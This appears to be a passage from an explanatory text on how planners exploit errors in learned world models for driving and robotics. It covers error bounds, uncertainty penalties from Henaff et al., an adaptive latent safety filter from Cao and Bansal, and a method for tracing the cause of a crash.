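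The 11-step entry corresponds to a car that earns 1 for every step it stays on the road, so never leaving the road is worth 11 in total with an effective horizon of 11. One of its two actions always keeps it on the road. The other has a 1% chance at each step of putting it in a ditch permanently, which lowers the total to 10. If the model swaps the two actions, both gaps are exactly 1, and a longer horizon would make them larger.

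The agent can lose more than $\varepsilon$ even when a pair is not $\varepsilon$-exploitable. In the first example, the true gap between the routes is 0.25 and the model's is 0.04, so the pair doesn't count as $\varepsilon$-exploitable for $\varepsilon=0.05$. The planner still chooses C and loses 0.25, because it takes the highest score even if the lead is small. Within the safe horizon, the error in every policy's value is at most $\varepsilon$, which the proof relies on, so the agent can lose at most $2\varepsilon$ by choosing the wrong policy.

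The formula would be hard to apply to a real car. It covers environments with a finite number of states and actions, all fully visible to the agent, but steering angles vary continuously and cameras don't capture everything. Calculating $\delta$ also requires knowing the true transitions. Because $\delta$ is the largest error anywhere, one bad prediction about a road the car never uses could reduce the safe horizon to a step or two.

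The results also concern the worst pair of policies in the set, but a planner may never choose either one. At the two bends, always taking A is best in both the model and the real world, so a planner that found the best policy would do no harm. In four small examples with an effective horizon of 10, the formula gave upper bounds of 5.6 to 8.8 on the size of a reversal, while the largest actual reversals were 0, 0, 0.66 and 4.35.

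### Why more search finds more errors

A planner is more likely to run into a model's overestimates than its other errors. It looks for the plan with the highest score, and overestimating a plan raises its score.

Suppose the model correctly estimates that route A takes 12 seconds. The planner also considers some unfamiliar plans that each actually take 14 seconds, but the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 second. An unfamiliar plan appears faster than A only if its estimate is more than 2 seconds too low, which happens 2.3% of the time.

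| Unfamiliar plans considered | Chance that at least one appears faster than A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 300 | 99.9% |

Although the estimates are right on average, the car almost always takes a slow plan when it has 300 to choose from. Real plans resemble one another and share some of their errors, so the chance of taking a slow one would rise more gradually with the number of plans. However, the cross-entropy method would concentrate its later samples near the underestimated plans.

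An engineer who tested this model on randomly chosen plans would find an average error of zero. Wang and colleagues make the same point about a model's uncertainty estimates, which can be accurate on average and still be wrong for the plans that the planner selects.

### Penalising uncertain plans

An agent that keeps learning as it acts can correct some of these errors, because it visits the states that its model overrates and records what happens there. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings can't do this, so *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) adds a penalty for uncertainty.

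They used 45 minutes of traffic-camera footage of an American motorway, which contained 5,596 car trajectories. A world model learned to predict the surroundings of a car from its acceleration and steering. They then trained a policy network inside the model to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[C(\hat s_{t+i})+\lambda\,U(\hat s_{t+i})\big]$$

The cost $C$ rises when the car is close to other vehicles or overlaps the lane markings. The uncertainty $U$ is the summed variance of predictions from several copies of the model, each with different parts of the network switched off at random. All the copies receive the same random input for what other drivers will do, so $U$ is intended to measure what the model hasn't learned and to leave out the ordinary unpredictability of traffic.

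| Training | Predicted cost | Uncertainty | Actual distance | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.05 | 1,081.2 | 14.9 m | 0% |
| With the penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 m | 73.5% |

A success meant reaching the end of the stretch without a collision or leaving the road. The policy trained without the penalty had a lower predicted cost than the one trained with it, but it never succeeded, while a car that kept its speed and direction succeeded 16.2% of the time. Through gradient training, the policy had learned to exploit the model's errors, just as a search over plans would. Henaff and colleagues measured real performance by success rather than by the same cost, so this result is close to the formal definition but doesn't quite fit it.

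The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the car, which probably made the test harder than real driving. Predicting further ahead during training also improved the results, even though the theory recommends a short horizon for an inaccurate model. The penalty discourages the policy from going where the model is unreliable, whereas the safe horizon has to allow for policies that go there.

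Wang and colleagues describe two extensions of this idea from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, which make an agent pessimistic about uncertain predictions when it learns from fixed data. They also cite COMBO, a later paper that reports settings where the uncertainty estimates were poor enough to harm performance. The copies of a model in an ensemble can all share a mistake. If every recording of route C came from an early morning, the copies might agree on a chance of about 0.99, the penalty would be close to zero, and the planner would still choose C.

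### Widening the margin as errors appear

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use the errors that a robot observes while it is working. Their method extends the latent safety filter, which overrides an action if the predicted next state has too low a safety value. At each step, the new filter does the following:

1. It compares the latent state that the model predicted, $\hat z_t$, with the one that the encoder infers from the new observation, $z_t$. The error is $e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert_2$.
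2. It sets a radius $q$ from the errors so far, so that a chosen share of errors should fall within it.
3. It predicts the next state, and looks for the lowest safety value among all the latent states within $q$ of that prediction.
4. It compares that lowest value with the threshold, where the ordinary filter would use the value of the prediction itself.

For example, the car that can turn but not brake has a safety value of $x-0.8$ when it is $x$ metres from the wall. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the model predicts a distance of 1 metre, which gives a value of 0.2. If the filter allows for an error of 5 centimetres, based on the model's recent errors, the lowest possible value is 0.15 and the car continues. If it allows for 15 centimetres, the lowest possible value is 0.05 and the filter turns the car away. The real filter measures its radius in the latent space, where distances have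 no simple physical meaning.

The radius adapts through a target error rate $\alpha_t$, with a lower rate giving a larger radius. With Cao and Bansal's settings, the rate starts at 0.20, falls by 0.04 whenever an error exceeds the radius, and rises by 0.01 whenever it doesn't. Four errors within the radius therefore offset one that exceeds it, so over time about a fifth of the errors exceed the radius. The radius also has an upper limit, $q_{\max}$, because a very large radius would include latent states that correspond to nothing real. The filter starts at this limit, before it has observed any errors.

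The first test of the new filter used a simulated car that reached a slippery patch, where it travelled at 1.5 times the speed the model had learned. An ordinary latent filter let the car hit an obstacle. So did UNISafe, which Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy designed for unfamiliar situations, because its ensemble's predictions still agreed on the slippery patch. A third filter, ACoFi, checked whether successive safety estimates were consistent, and they were, because they all came from the same wrong model. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the patch, and the new filter steered it away in time.

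In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The new filter caused the fewest failures under normal conditions. When Cao and Bansal introduced delays or changed the model's time step, UNISafe had fewer failures, but it often stalled without finishing. The new filter had the highest success rate in those tests.

Another test used a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In each condition, the arm replayed 20 recorded throws that had missed and 20 that had gone in, using each filter. Under familiar conditions, all the filters rescued many of the misses. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, only UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many. When the camera images were 10 steps old, the best of the older filters rescued half as many as the new one. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as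 long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

Cao and Bansal prove a loose limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings from the vase test and an episode of 100 steps, the limit is 47% of steps, and it holds with 95% probability. The proof also assumes that new episodes resemble the ones used for calibration, which would be false if the road had since become slippery. The limit applies to prediction errors, not collisions, so Cao and Bansal don't claim a formal guarantee of safety.

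The filter can respond only to errors that appear before the danger. A slippery road makes every prediction slightly wrong, which gives the filter several steps of warning. On route C, the model's predictions of the car's movement may be correct until the lorry appears.

### Finding the fault after a failure

If the car hits a lorry on route C, an engineer needs to know whether to repair the model, the cost function or something else. Wang and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, and treat later errors as consequences. The engineer needs records of what the car observed, predicted, scored, chose and did to apply this rule.

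| What the records show | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The image was two seconds old when planning began | Observation |
| The model gave C a 1% chance of a collision, and the cost included collisions | Prediction |
| The model gave C a 30% chance of a collision, and the cost had no term for collisions | Objective |
| The planner chose A, but the car steered into the opposite lane | Execution |

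If the 1% estimate came from having only early-morning recordings, the fault under this rule lies further back, in the data. The planner's high score for C resulted from that fault, and changing the cost would not correct it. Wang and colleagues also describe a case that is easy to misread. The cost includes a term for a hazard, but the model underestimates the hazard, so the total cost comes out too low, just as it would if the user had left the term out.

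One crash doesn't prove that the 1% estimate was wrong, since events with a 1% chance sometimes happen. Three crashes in ten trips would be strong evidence that it was wrong, because a true rate of 1% would produce that many in only about one of every 9,000 sets of ten trips.

A difference between the predicted and observed states can come from a faulty model, an old image, a gust of wind or a command that the car never carried out, so the difference alone doesn't identify the cause. Safety filters make unexecuted commands more likely. Suppose the planner proposes route C, the filter stops the car instead, and the log records "route C, no collision". A model trained on that log would learn that route C is safer than it is, so the log has to record the action that the car actually took.

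To test predictions without waiting for crashes, Wang and colleagues recommend scoring the same set of plans twice, once with the learned model and once with an independent simulator or on a test track. If $\hat\tau$ is the plan the learned model selects, $\tau^*$ is the best plan according to the reference, and $U_{\text{ref}}$ is the score in the reference, the loss from relying on the model is

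$$U_{\text{ref}}(\tau^*)-U_{\text{ref}}(\hat\tau)$$

At the bend, the loss is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. A model that gave C a chance of 0.90 would have a loss of zero, so the test separates errors that change the decision from those that don't. Wang and colleagues present the test as a proposal, not an established method.

A loss of zero doesn't show that the objective is right, because both scores use the same one. If the objective has no term for grass, crossing the verge can score best in both the model and the simulator. To catch this, the engineer has to show the predicted result to the people affected and ask whether they want it. The simulator may also share the model's mistakes, for instance if its traffic comes from the same early-morning recordings. If the planner never proposed route A, the test can give a loss of zero for choosing C, because it didn't compare C with A.
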